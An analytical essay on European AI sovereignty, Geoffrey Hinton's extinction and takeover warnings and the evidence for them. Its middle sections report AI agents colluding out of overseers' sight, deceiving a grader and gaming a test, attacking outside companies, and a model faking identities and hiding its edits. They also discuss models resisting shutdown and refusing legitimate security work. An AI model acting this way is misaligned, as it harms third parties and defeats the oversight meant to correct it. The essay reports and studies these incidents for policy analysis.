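The best argument against Mensch is that most of the economic benefit of AI will probably go to those who use it. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries pull ahead more by spreading a new technology through their whole economy than by inventing it. The United States overtook Britain in the late nineteenth century partly because it trained many more ordinary engineers to use machine tools.

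Applied to AI, the argument is that Europe should buy the best models available and put its money and effort into using them. Only about one EU company in five uses AI, by Mistral's figures. Doubling that share might well do more for productivity than building a European model that performs like the previous year's American ones. A government that steers its hospitals or tax offices towards a weaker model gets worse results in every task they use it for. In 78% of their choices, graders preferred Claude Opus 5.5 to Large 4, which gives some idea of the difference.

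The Commission has supported both sides of this argument. In September 2025 von der Leyen told the European Parliament that "a European AI is essential for our future independence". A year later she put the emphasis on using AI. That same month, the Commission-backed Scaleup Europe Fund and Samsung co-led Mistral's funding round.

The reply is that a supplier, or its government, can cut off access to the best models. This has happened once, in June, when an American export-control directive forced Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Nolan. Stock says that customers in finance, manufacturing and healthcare now ask for "business continuity" before anything else. He has a product to sell them, but their request is reasonable.

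On 16 June, during the cut-off, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Fable 5 a score of 60 on the version of the index then in use. The best model still available was Claude Opus 4.8, also from Anthropic, with 56, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 55. The best open-weight models had 44. A European company that lost Fable 5 and switched to Opus 4.8 spent less than three weeks using a model that scored four points lower. A company that had chosen one of the best open-weight models to avoid the risk of a cut-off was using a model that scored 16 points lower than Fable 5 the whole time. Few companies can have built much on Fable 5, because it was very new.

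On these numbers, the June episode only weakly supports giving up American models. A company can use the best model day to day and keep an open-weight one ready on European servers. If it lost access to the best model for three weeks a year, it would use the weaker one 6% of the time. This works only if the company has reserved enough computing capacity and its staff have practised the switch, which few companies are likely to have done.

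A second incident that summer showed that a closed model can fail its users in an emergency even when no government intervenes. In July, after OpenAI's models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Hugging Face's security team tried to use Anthropic's models to respond. The models refused much of the work because their safeguards treated it as hacking, so the team switched to an open-weight model from Z.ai. But Z.ai is Chinese, so the incident supports the case for open-weight models more than the case for European ones.

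The reply is stronger for governments than for companies. The next directive could cover every American model and last for years. By the time it comes, European economies may depend on AI far more than they did in June 2026. Even a threat to cut off access would give an American president leverage in a trade dispute, and that leverage would grow as Europe adopted more AI. No single company has a reason to pay for protection against this because everyone would benefit, which is a good argument for public money.

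But it is an argument for a particular kind of public spending. To make such a threat less effective, Europe needs a decent open-weight model, though not the world's best, that someone in Europe keeps up to date. It also needs enough computing under European control to run that model for essential services. Mistral built something close to such a model on 10 megawatts. The gigafactories could provide the computing, but only if member countries reserve capacity for an emergency and do not let foreign cloud companies fill it.

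Mensch wants more than a fallback, because he thinks Europe should compete at the frontier. If AI keeps improving quickly, a fallback may end up too far behind the best models to be of much use, and he will have been right. But seven sites that together barely exceed one American data centre from two years earlier would not close the gap.

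## What did Geoffrey Hinton tell the leaders?

The clearest report of Hinton's message in Dublin is *‘Godfather of AI’ warns humanity could be ‘toast’* (Burne, 2026), published in the Irish Examiner the next morning. Hinton reportedly warned that humanity could be "toast" if people cannot control AI, and urged caution while the leaders debated regulation and global governance. The article's headline and introduction do not make clear whether he gave the warning to the leaders, to reporters, or to both.

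In August, *Engineer Who Helped Create AI Says 'We're Toast'* (Oliveto, 2026) had already reported Hinton as saying that we are toast if AI becomes smarter than humans. That version is bleaker than the Dublin wording, because Hinton thinks AI will probably become smarter than humans but still thinks people might learn to control it. The difference may come from the headline writers, but the Dublin wording is closer to his usual argument.

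Hinton planned to warn the leaders about superintelligence, drawing on lectures that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had just given in Toronto. The Telegraph reported the plan on 12 November, and Sanganee (2026) retold the story in *Nobelprisvindende professor advarer*, published in the Danish newspaper B.T. on the day of the meeting. Both articles describe only what he planned to say, but he probably kept to it, since he had been giving much the same warning all autumn.

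### Three years or 18 months?

In B.T.'s article, Hinton says he used to tell people that AI might become smarter than us within 10 years. He says he then heard at Christiano's lectures that it might happen within 18 months, which frightened him. The headline says he warned that AI will kill us in three years, but nothing he says in the article supports this.

Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on making advanced AI do what people intend, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He spoke on the evenings of 9, 10 and 11 November in a series that Hinton hosts, according to the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*. He opened by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", as quoted by Wells (2026) in *Driverless*. By a takeover he meant that AI systems would be pursuing their own goals and nobody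 could stop them. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die as a result.

The three-year figure therefore comes from Christiano. The headline turned a high risk into a certainty and a loss of control into everyone's death, and it attributed the warning to a different speaker.

A repost on the American site ZeroHedge mentions an 18-month warning instead. That figure apparently comes from the same Telegraph interview, where Hinton was relaying what he had understood from Christiano. But Christiano himself is quoted in Field (2026), *‘Sock puppets’*, as speaking of three years and of "meaningful risks even in the next six to 12 months". A third alarming headline that week, in Newsweek, was about an AI accident being the most likely reason you will die. The headline, linked in Gibbs (2026), *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, names an OpenAI board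 member as the source, meaning Christiano.

Both men have also given probabilities, which are easy to confuse but refer to different events. Hinton's appear in Constantin (2026), *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, and in Benčić (2026), *Čuveni nobelovac*, a Croatian report on his BBC Newsnight interview in October. Christiano's, given around the time of the lectures, appear in Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, and in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

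| Who | Estimate | Of what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | 10 to 20% | AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades | Constantin, October |
| Hinton | 10%, which he called not unreasonable | AI causes human extinction within ten years | Benčić |
| Christiano | "high risk" | AI takeover within three years | Wells |
| Christiano | about 1 in 3 | AI powerful enough to overthrow the government exists within a year, if nobody slows down | Patel |
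| Christiano | about 10% | AI takeover next year | Constantin, November |

Hinton's 10% risk over ten years, spread evenly, is about 1% a year. Christiano's figure for next year is ten times that. The comparison is rough, because people might survive a takeover and Hinton would presumably expect more of the risk in the later years. Still, judging by these figures, Hinton was a good deal less alarmed than Christiano, whose warning the press misattributed to him. The lectures seem to have moved Hinton towards Christiano's view, and he may have sounded more urgent in Dublin than he would have a week earlier.

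### The argument

Hinton has made much the same case since he left Google in 2023. It runs roughly like this:

1. AI will become more intelligent than people, possibly within a few years.
2. An AI that pursues goals has a reason to keep itself running and to gain control, whatever those goals are.
3. Nobody knows how to make sure that such an AI wants what people want, or how to control it if it does not.
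4. If it took over, people would not get a second chance.

Governments therefore have to act before anyone builds one.

Hinton has changed his mind most about timing. In Toronto he said that for most of his career he and his colleagues had assumed it would be good if neural networks became more intelligent than people. Field reports that he now thinks superintelligence is closer than he ever believed. Hinton gave an interview to Channel 4 News in the week after Dublin, and Kennedy (2026) writes in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* that Hinton thinks we are close to recursive self-improvement, the stage at which AI systems develop their own successors without human help and an intelligence explosion would begin.

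An AI would not need a fear of death or a survival instinct to try to keep itself running. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to keep its website online. The agent cannot do this if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. Money, passwords and computing power are useful in the same way, because they help with almost any task. Very different final goals therefore lead to the same intermediate ones, which philosophers call instrumental convergence.

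Hinton was already warning of this in May 2023, when *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ warns of ‘nightmare scenario’* (Taylor, 2023) reported his fear that AI would set itself objectives such as gaining power. That October, *Rogue AI will learn to ‘manipulate people’* (Hogg, 2023) reported his warning that AI would learn to manipulate people so that they did not switch it off. This is his answer to the common objection that we can always switch AI off. A person has to do that, and a system much better than any human at persuasion might talk them out of it.

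Hinton told Kennedy that the AI would be dangerous if it saw people as an obstacle to its goals, even if it didn't hate them, because it would have many ways to get rid of them.

In Toronto Hinton called building an AI that wants the right things "the central difficulty", because an AI can be intelligent without wanting what we want. Developers shape a model's behaviour partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Christiano helped to invent. People rate the model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Hinton objects that a system can learn to produce answers people like without pursuing the goals those people intended. A model that shares its graders' aims and a model that has only learned to please them will behave alike as long as the graders can tell good work from bad. They will behave differently when the work is too difficult for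 the graders to judge, which would be most of the time with a superintelligent system.

Hinton compares people in that position to a five-year-old who has to supervise a very tough adult, except that the gap in intelligence could be much larger. He also says there are few examples in nature of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one. One is a baby, which gets its way because its mother cares about it. In 2025 he suggested copying this example and said developers should try to give AI something like a maternal instinct (Shein, 2025, *Godfather of AI Proposes Maternal Programming Amid Dire Warnings for Humanity*). Hinton admitted that he did not know how to do this technically, so it is more of a research goal than a plan.

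None of the four claims has to be certain for the conclusion to follow. If someone gives each of the first three an even chance, assuming the ones before it are true, the combined chance is one in eight, which is within Hinton's 10 to 20%. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, had dismissed that estimate as unscientific. Hinton responded in October that he was not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would get on a bus if told it had a 10% chance of crashing. People can avoid that risk by staying off the bus, but the comparison works less well for a government that fears a rival will develop AI anyway.

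That worry is also why he wants governments to act rather than leave the matter to companies. A company that slows down alone loses customers and researchers to those that do not. Hinton told Kennedy it was good that Anthropic warns of the dangers, but he was not convinced by its reason for carrying on, which is that China might otherwise get there first. He would rather slow everyone down. According to TechRadar's *‘It might be that we would have been better off’*, he has even said it might turn out to be true that "we would have been better off never developing it". But he says people could still do a lot to prevent disaster, and that they are putting far too little effort into working out how to share the planet with a superintelligent AI.

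### Jobs and cyberattacks

The programme in Dublin also gave Hinton two subjects closer to the leaders' daily work, employment and cybersecurity.

The best guide to Hinton's views on employment is what he had said before. In June 2025, on the podcast The Diary of a CEO, he predicted that AI would replace routine intellectual work as machines had replaced muscle. His example was his niece, who answers complaint letters for a health service. Each letter used to take her 25 minutes, but now a chatbot drafts the reply and it takes five minutes, so one person can do the work of five.

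Whether the other four lose their jobs depends on how much more of the work people want. Hinton thinks people would like almost unlimited health care, so doctors who work five times as fast could see five times as many patients. But a health service does not need five times as many replies to complaints, and he expects demand for most office work to be limited in the same way. He has advised young people to become plumbers, because machines are still bad at manual work.

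Hinton has recommended a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, though he doubts that money can replace the sense of purpose people get from a job. He told the Financial Times in September 2025 that AI would make a few people much richer and most people poorer, and he blamed the economic system for this, not the technology. European leaders have a particular reason to worry because their welfare states depend heavily on taxes and contributions from wages. If companies replaced many workers with AI, revenue would fall just as more people claimed benefits.

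His view of cybersecurity had changed more by the time of the Dublin meeting. In the 2025 podcast he worried mainly about criminals using AI, and he said he had spread his savings across three banks in case an attack brought one down. By autumn 2026 he was also talking about AI agents that attack without being told to. The main example was the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Hinton told the Guardian on 13 October that people used to treat rogue agents communicating with one another as science fiction, and that it had since "all happened".

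Cybersecurity therefore connects the two halves of his message. Even a leader who does not believe in superintelligence can see why AI systems that break out of a test and hack another company are a problem for police and intelligence services.

### From Washington to Dublin

Dublin was Hinton's second closed meeting with politicians in about two months. On 16 September he had gone to the US Capitol for a briefing that Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, organised for senators of both parties. Curi (2026) broke the news in *Scoop* a week earlier and reported that Sanders wanted to discuss the "extraordinary dangers" of AI. The other speakers on the programme were Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*).

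The Capitol meeting is a useful guide to Dublin because it had a similar format and Hinton spoke publicly as he left. He said that Congress had "perhaps a year" to set limits, according to a translation of HuffPost Greece's report of 22 September (Fourlis, 2026). An automatic summary above the article, which is weaker evidence than a quotation, adds that he warned of AI systems that improve themselves and proposed a law requiring shut-down mechanisms in advanced models. Rand Paul, a Republican senator from Kentucky, objected that this could hold back innovation.

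This proposal is in tension with Hinton's own argument. A built-in switch would fail in the case he fears most if a superintelligent AI could talk people out of using it or copy itself to computers elsewhere. The switch makes more sense for the systems of 2026, which people can still stop if they notice a problem in time. It could contain an accident and give researchers more time to work on the harder problem of controlling superintelligent AI.

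A week after the briefing, Sanders presented a bill that went much further. Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence with a seat in the cabinet. The timing alone does not show that Hinton shaped the bill.

On 28 September, Hinton and more than 20 other researchers published a warning about an intelligence explosion through the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy. They included Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*). They wrote in a personal capacity. Even so, senior people at competing labs rarely sign a paper saying that their own line of work could lead to human extinction.

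They argue that AI that automates AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. Their evidence comes partly from Anthropic, where AI's share of approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI did with only light supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The second measure is more relevant because writing code is only part of research, but it covers only a few months. They suggest, based on what they call tentative extrapolations, that by mid-2028 AI could carry out research projects lasting months. A single leading developer might then have the equivalent of millions of top human researchers.

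The paper also predicts benefits, such as medical cures that arrive years earlier. It warns that AI could change society faster than people can adapt, that humans could lose control of it, and that checks on power could weaken. Weaker checks on power would concern a government even if the AI did exactly as it was told, because whoever owned the millions of artificial researchers could become more powerful than most states.

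They ask governments to prepare now, before an explosion begins, because afterwards "the window for action may close". The Wall Street Journal presented the paper as a call for urgent oversight of self-improving systems. The EU's AI Act took about three years from proposal to adoption, and a process that squeezes years of progress into months would be over before a law like that could pass. If the mid-2028 date is right, AI would be running long research projects at about the time the first EU gigafactories open.

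On 13 October Hinton and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in an open letter with a narrower and more concrete request. According to Constantin, they want an international body to set containment standards for AI models capable of hacking and to record containment failures. Containment means keeping a model inside the computers where its developer runs it, so that it cannot reach the internet or other systems without permission. In July about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents got out of such an environment.

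A standard might, for example, specify how a lab must isolate a test network before it runs a model above a certain level of hacking skill, and who must monitor the model. The record would work more like accident reporting in aviation, where airlines learn from their competitors' crashes. At present, the public often relies on the company or the victims to disclose that a model has escaped.

The EU already has a partial version of this. The AI Act requires companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in Europe to report serious incidents to the Commission. But EU law has limited reach over a model that an American lab is still testing internally and has not put on the European market, and the models in the July break-in were internal. That gap is a good reason to want an international body as well.

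Of everything Hinton asked for that autumn, the containment body was probably the request best suited to Dublin. The leaders could agree to press for an international body together, and Costa had already put Europe's contribution to global AI governance on the agenda. They could not pass a shut-down law at an informal meeting, and the companies closest to automating AI research are American. To support the body, the 27 governments needed to agree only that a model able to hack should be kept where its developer put it, not on how likely human extinction is. Hinton had signed the letter a month earlier, so he may well have raised the proposal, but nothing published from the meeting confirms this.

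## How well supported are Hinton's warnings?

The evidence for Hinton's warnings is strongest on cyberattacks and weakest on jobs. On control, AI agents in two July 2026 incidents broke limits that people had set for them. But nobody can yet test a superintelligent system, so the inference from those incidents to human extinction still rests on argument. The speed of progress is hard to judge because the best evidence comes from the AI companies, and their reports support different conclusions.

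### Loss of control

The fullest outside account of the break-in at Hugging Face is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It describes what two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research found during six days at OpenAI in July and August.

OpenAI was running a hacking test called ExploitGym with tens of thousands of agents. Each agent received a program with a known weakness and had to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. The instructions prohibited any other method. But the test's developers estimate that the intended method does not work for 30 to 40% of the programs, so many agents were accidentally given an impossible task.

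OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but some discovered that they could leave messages for one another in shared company software. About 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they worked out how to produce the flags without doing the task. Their written reasoning shows that they expected an automatic grader to check how they had got the flags, so they looked for ways to deceive it. About 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the grader worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up that check, and the agents could have passed with the flags they already had.

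This is a good example of what Hinton fears from AI that pursues goals. Nobody asked the agents to attack another company. They had an ordinary goal, passing a test, and attacked because access to the company's servers looked useful for it. They described the attack in their reasoning as out of bounds and unethical, but they went ahead anyway. Of the 533 agents that had spent some hours on the message board when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in.

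Hinton expects an AI with goals to try to keep itself running, yet some of these agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own task or crash their own run, because the results would help the others. The behavior is hardly reassuring, but it suggests that how developers train a model matters as much as the general logic of goals. One researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained its agents to work together in some situations, which might explain why they accepted requests from one another.

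METR's investigation had limits. About 95% of the attacking agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and METR could not run that model. OpenAI chose the dates METR could examine, which left out a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and could redact the report. The transcripts were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the remaining 5% of the attackers. METR says it cannot rule out that this model misled the investigators. This matters most for the account of the agents' motives, which depends a good deal on the model's judgement. The number of agents on the message board depends little on it.

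The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had its own incident later that month. It gave seven models a hacking challenge on a simulated network and ran it 122 times. The agents had internet access so that they could download tools, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents acted against real people or organisations unconnected to the test in 10 of the runs. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

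Mythos 5 did this kind of thing far more often than the other models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports it in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or about one in five, compared with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs and none of the 44 runs by the other five models. This could mean that some developers have trained their models to behave, in which case Hinton is wrong that nobody knows how, or that the other models were not capable enough to try. The figures cannot settle which, because the models differed in ability as well as training.

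AISI accepts part of the blame. In some runs a mistake in the instructions gave the agent reason to think that no legitimate solution existed, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. But a human tester would have known this without being told, and in some runs the agent misbehaved even though it had everything it needed to solve the task properly. AISI also stresses that the agents did not break out of their test environment, because it had deliberately given them internet access.

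Mythos 5 may have taken its victims for part of the exercise. It called them "personas" in its reasoning. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study for AISI, tested this explanation. The researchers simulated the moment before the attack and added more and more information that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With 16 such additions, the model still attacked in every sample, even though it usually said that an attack would harm a real person when the researchers asked it directly. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

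So the model could give the right answer to a question and then act against it while working on a hard task. Six of the seven models in this experiment often did the same, although for three of them the mismatch was clear only with some wordings of the question. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the training meant to make Mythos 5 behave well may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. Their suggestion is close to Hinton's objection that a model can learn to produce answers people like without learning to share those people's goals.

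The evidence from newer models is mixed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack in these replays, but its reasoning more often mentioned that it might be in a test, and the researchers think this explains part of the improvement. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders more often than two earlier OpenAI models. Järviniemi and colleagues then left GPT-6 Astra out of their replays because it noticed too often that the situation was simulated. If models increasingly recognise tests, their good behaviour in tests becomes weaker evidence of how they behave elsewhere.

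The main argument against Hinton here is that both incidents look like engineering failures that people can fix. In both accounts the agents were trying to complete or pass tasks people had given them, not to take over anything, and people stopped them with ordinary measures. AISI shut its test down within an hour of noticing strange traffic on 28 July, and has since promised tighter internet controls and live monitoring. But the misbehaviour had begun on 25 July, and AISI says that in several cases only an alert human prevented something worse. Better isolation should work as long as people are better at building barriers than models are at finding gaps in them, and Hinton argues that this will not last.

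The July incidents make it much more plausible than in 2023 that goal-directed AI will ignore its limits and that developers do not know how to reliably prevent this. They are little help in estimating how likely a takeover is, because that also depends on how soon AI will become much more capable.

### How fast AI is improving

According to Constantin, Hinton told the Guardian in October that "we only have a couple of years to adapt" to the "alien beings" people are creating. Such a short timescale depends largely on AI taking over AI research. Three leading labs published figures on this in the autumn of 2026.

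According to Stan, the most striking figure is Anthropic's, the rise from 1% to 26% in lightly supervised work that the intelligence-explosion paper cites. Anthropic based this estimate on ratings by its own models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

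Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal measure of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to them.

These reports are consistent, because the share of the work that AI does is different from the speed of progress. Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI instantly does 26 days' worth of the work. People still need 74 days for the rest, so the project goes only 1.35 times as fast. In general, if AI does a share *p* of the work, the project goes at most 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast.

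| Share of the work that AI does instantly | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 95% | 20 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

The gain is probably smaller than the table suggests. Staff have to check what AI produces, and they tend to give it the tasks it is good at, which may not be the ones that delay a project. Experiments also need chips, and a training run that takes a month still takes a month if AI wrote the code. However, the table is based on a fixed amount of work, and AI can also run experiments that nobody had time for. OpenAI's 46% does not belong in the table because it is a success rate on tasks that staff chose to hand over, not a share of all its research.

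The table also shows why DeepMind's finding is only moderately reassuring. Automating the first half of the work can at most double the speed, while going from 95 to 99% automation can multiply it by five. If an intelligence explosion happened, most of the acceleration would come near the end, and a lab could truthfully report no speed-up shortly before a large one. But the last few per cent might also be by far the hardest to automate. For example, people may remain the bottleneck for years in deciding which experiments are worth running.

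DeepMind's message changed somewhat within weeks. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its senior leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported. The October report deserves more weight because it cites measurements, but it only covers the period up to the autumn, and the lab may have seen something new since.

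Some experts expect a much longer wait than Hinton does. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation, meaning it is as likely to come after that year as before it. But he also gave a chance of about 20% that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. That is roughly the outcome Hinton warns about, on roughly the same schedule, since Hinton's couple of years would end in late 2028.

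The disagreement about dates therefore mattered less for the leaders in Dublin than it may have seemed. EU laws take years to pass, so a government that accepts Erdil's numbers should still prepare for the possibility that superintelligence arrives early. But it would have more reason than Hinton to avoid measures that only make sense if superintelligence is about to arrive.

### Cyberattacks

The evidence on cyberattacks became stronger after the meeting. On 1 December AISI published the results of its hardest test so far, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the July attack on Hugging Face, never broke in.

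The network had stronger defences than AISI's earlier ones, and its designers had not planted a way in, so the models had to find their own routes. As recently as April, AISI had announced the first model to complete an attack on a much easier simulation, a small and weakly defended company network.

The attacks were also fast and cheap. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 runs. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, and the median cost was $168. At that price, an attacker could try to hack hundreds of companies for the monthly salary of a few skilled hackers.

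But the conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a set-up mistake gave the models some unintended access at the start. OpenAI's ordinary customers get models with these safeguards on. A real company may also notice an intruder and remove it. This is perhaps the most important difference, because an attacker who has to stay hidden must work more slowly and can try fewer things.

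The attack on Hugging Face partly fills this gap, since Hugging Face is a real company with a security team. Its defences did not keep the agents out of its servers on 11 July, but the company cut them off on 13 July. The attack also took hundreds of agents, far more than in AISI's test, and began with working login details that one agent found exposed on the internet.

Defenders can use the same models. A company that can test its own network for a few hundred dollars may find weaknesses before an attacker does. Large firms with staff who can fix what the models find will probably benefit first, while a hospital or a town council with old software may learn about more weaknesses than it can fix. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the test by saying that organisations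 must reassess their resilience now.

Hinton's main worry in 2025 was criminals using AI, and neither the test nor the Hugging Face attack is a case of that. A criminal would have to get around a model's safeguards or find a model without any. But Hinton was right about what the models can do, and if anything the evidence available in Dublin understated their abilities.

### Jobs

Hinton predicts that AI will replace much routine office work. Two large studies from 2025 tested for early signs of this and had different results.

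For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that chatbots seemed likely to affect, such as accounting, software development and customer support. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, and compared chatbot users with non-users before and after the tools appeared. They found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any occupation, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time.

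Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found more worrying evidence in records from ADP, the largest American payroll company (*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, 2025). In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% relative to less exposed occupations after late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations saw no similar decline. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them.

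Neither study fully isolates the effect of AI. The Danish study comes closer because its data show who used the tools, but it could miss harm to people whom employers never hired. The American study captures those missing hires and compares jobs within the same company, which removes the effect of a bad year for the company as a whole. But it measures how exposed an occupation is to AI, not whether a given employer used it. Young programmers might have suffered anyway, since technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic and interest rates then rose.

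The larger problem is that both studies are about the chatbots of 2023 to 2025. Agents that can finish a day's work on their own came later, and companies need time to reorganise around them. The studies show that AI had not caused mass unemployment by mid-2025, and that young office workers may have been the first affected. They are weak evidence against Hinton's prediction about the next ten years, but he has little evidence for it beyond examples such as his niece's complaint letters.

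### Huang's attack and the radiologists

Hinton's record of predictions about jobs is also what his critics attack most. In September 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang told the journalist Ezra Klein on a New York Times podcast: "All of his predictions have been wrong. Enough predictions." Huang has a financial interest in dismissing Hinton's warnings, because Nvidia sells most AI chips and a slowdown would reduce its sales, but he can point to a real example of a wrong prediction.

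In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He called it "completely obvious" that AI would do the job better than humans within five years, or ten at most. He compared a radiologist to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but has not yet looked down (Fortune, May 2026).

Both of his deadlines have now passed. The economist Christoph Herpfer told Fortune that the number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10% over the last ten years and that there is a "huge shortage" of them. A second Fortune (2026) article, from July, cites growth of about 12% between 2010 and 2022, but that figure is less useful because half of the period came before the forecast.

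Hinton has since told the New York Times that he spoke too broadly and meant only the analysis of images. He has also said that he misjudged the profession because he was thinking of a former student who only read scans, and that hospitals ordered more scans when radiologists became more efficient. His narrower prediction, that software would read scans better than a radiologist, is better supported. AI is now used in nearly every part of radiology, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls out tech leaders' "god complex"*, though wide use does not prove that the software outperforms radiologists at reading scans.

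Huang concludes from this that a job has a purpose involving many tasks, so machines can take over some of the tasks while the purpose and the job remain. A radiologist, for example, also talks to patients and advises other doctors. The argument works well for radiology but less well for a job that consists mostly of one task, such as answering complaints. It would not apply to an AI that could do all the tasks. Hinton now allows for growing demand in health care when he talks about jobs, so he seems to have learned from the mistake.

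The failed forecast is a good reason to distrust Hinton's dates, including his "couple of years." It is also a reason to be careful when he predicts what society will do with a machine from what the machine can do, because the forecast went wrong at that step. His jobs warning depends on that step more than his other warnings do.

The argument about control does not depend on Hinton's forecasting record in the same way. Researchers can test whether an AI agent will break rules to reach a goal, and Hinton's comments about radiologists do not change what the July incidents show. The incidents also show that Huang exaggerates, since METR has now documented the kind of communication between rogue agents that Hinton says people used to dismiss. Hinton's errors have not all been alarmist, since for most of his career he thought superintelligence was much further away than he does now.

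Hinton's answer to Huang, that he was not predicting anything specific, is fair, but it makes his warnings harder to check. Events could prove his confident 2016 claim wrong because it had a deadline, but no single outcome can disprove a 10 to 20% chance of extinction over some decades. A sceptic who halves the estimate because of Hinton's record still gets 5 to 10%, a higher risk of death than most people would accept when they travel.

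The radiologist example also shows that acting on a false alarm can do harm. Training a radiologist takes about a decade, so if medical schools had followed Hinton's advice in 2016, today's shortage would be much worse and hard to reverse. A government that is unsure about him can consider how much harm each proposal would do if he turned out to be wrong again. Common rules for isolating AI models that can hack would do little harm and would be useful anyway, while a permanent ban on superintelligence could mean giving up a great deal.

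## Where do Mensch and Hinton disagree?

Mensch and Hinton agree more about the AI agents of 2026 than about any AI that might follow. Both say that agents do things their developers do not expect and that somebody has to contain them. Mensch sees this as an engineering problem that some of his competitors have handled badly. Hinton expects the engineering to fail once AI is more intelligent than the engineers. Much of their disagreement over publishing model weights, the law and slowing AI development follows from this difference, although Mensch's commercial interests account for some of it.

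### Could AI escape human control?

In April 2024 Mensch called other technology executives' fascination with AI that outsmarts humans "very religious" (Hogg, 2024, *Millennial boss of French OpenAI challenger*). He said that as a strong atheist he did not believe in AGI (artificial general intelligence), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.

By February 2026 Mensch was a little more cautious. At a summit in New Delhi he said that extreme risks "are still science fiction" and that American executives' warnings about them were mostly "distraction tactics", according to *CEO of Mistral AI says warnings about extreme risks of artificial intelligence*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just suggested an international agency for AI like the one that inspects nuclear sites. Mensch replied that the real risk in the near future was AI's influence on how people think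 and vote, and that the executives warning of extreme risks owned the tools that could exert that influence.

Mensch and Hinton both worry about manipulation. Mensch fears manipulation by the owners of chatbots, so he wants more companies to offer them. Hinton worries that the AI itself could talk people out of switching it off, which more competition would not prevent.

Mensch has also argued that the idea of runaway self-improvement leaves out friction, the things that slow real projects down. He has a point, since the work that people still have to do limits how much AI can speed up research. But friction only delays the outcome, and Hinton's argument doesn't require AI to overtake people quickly.

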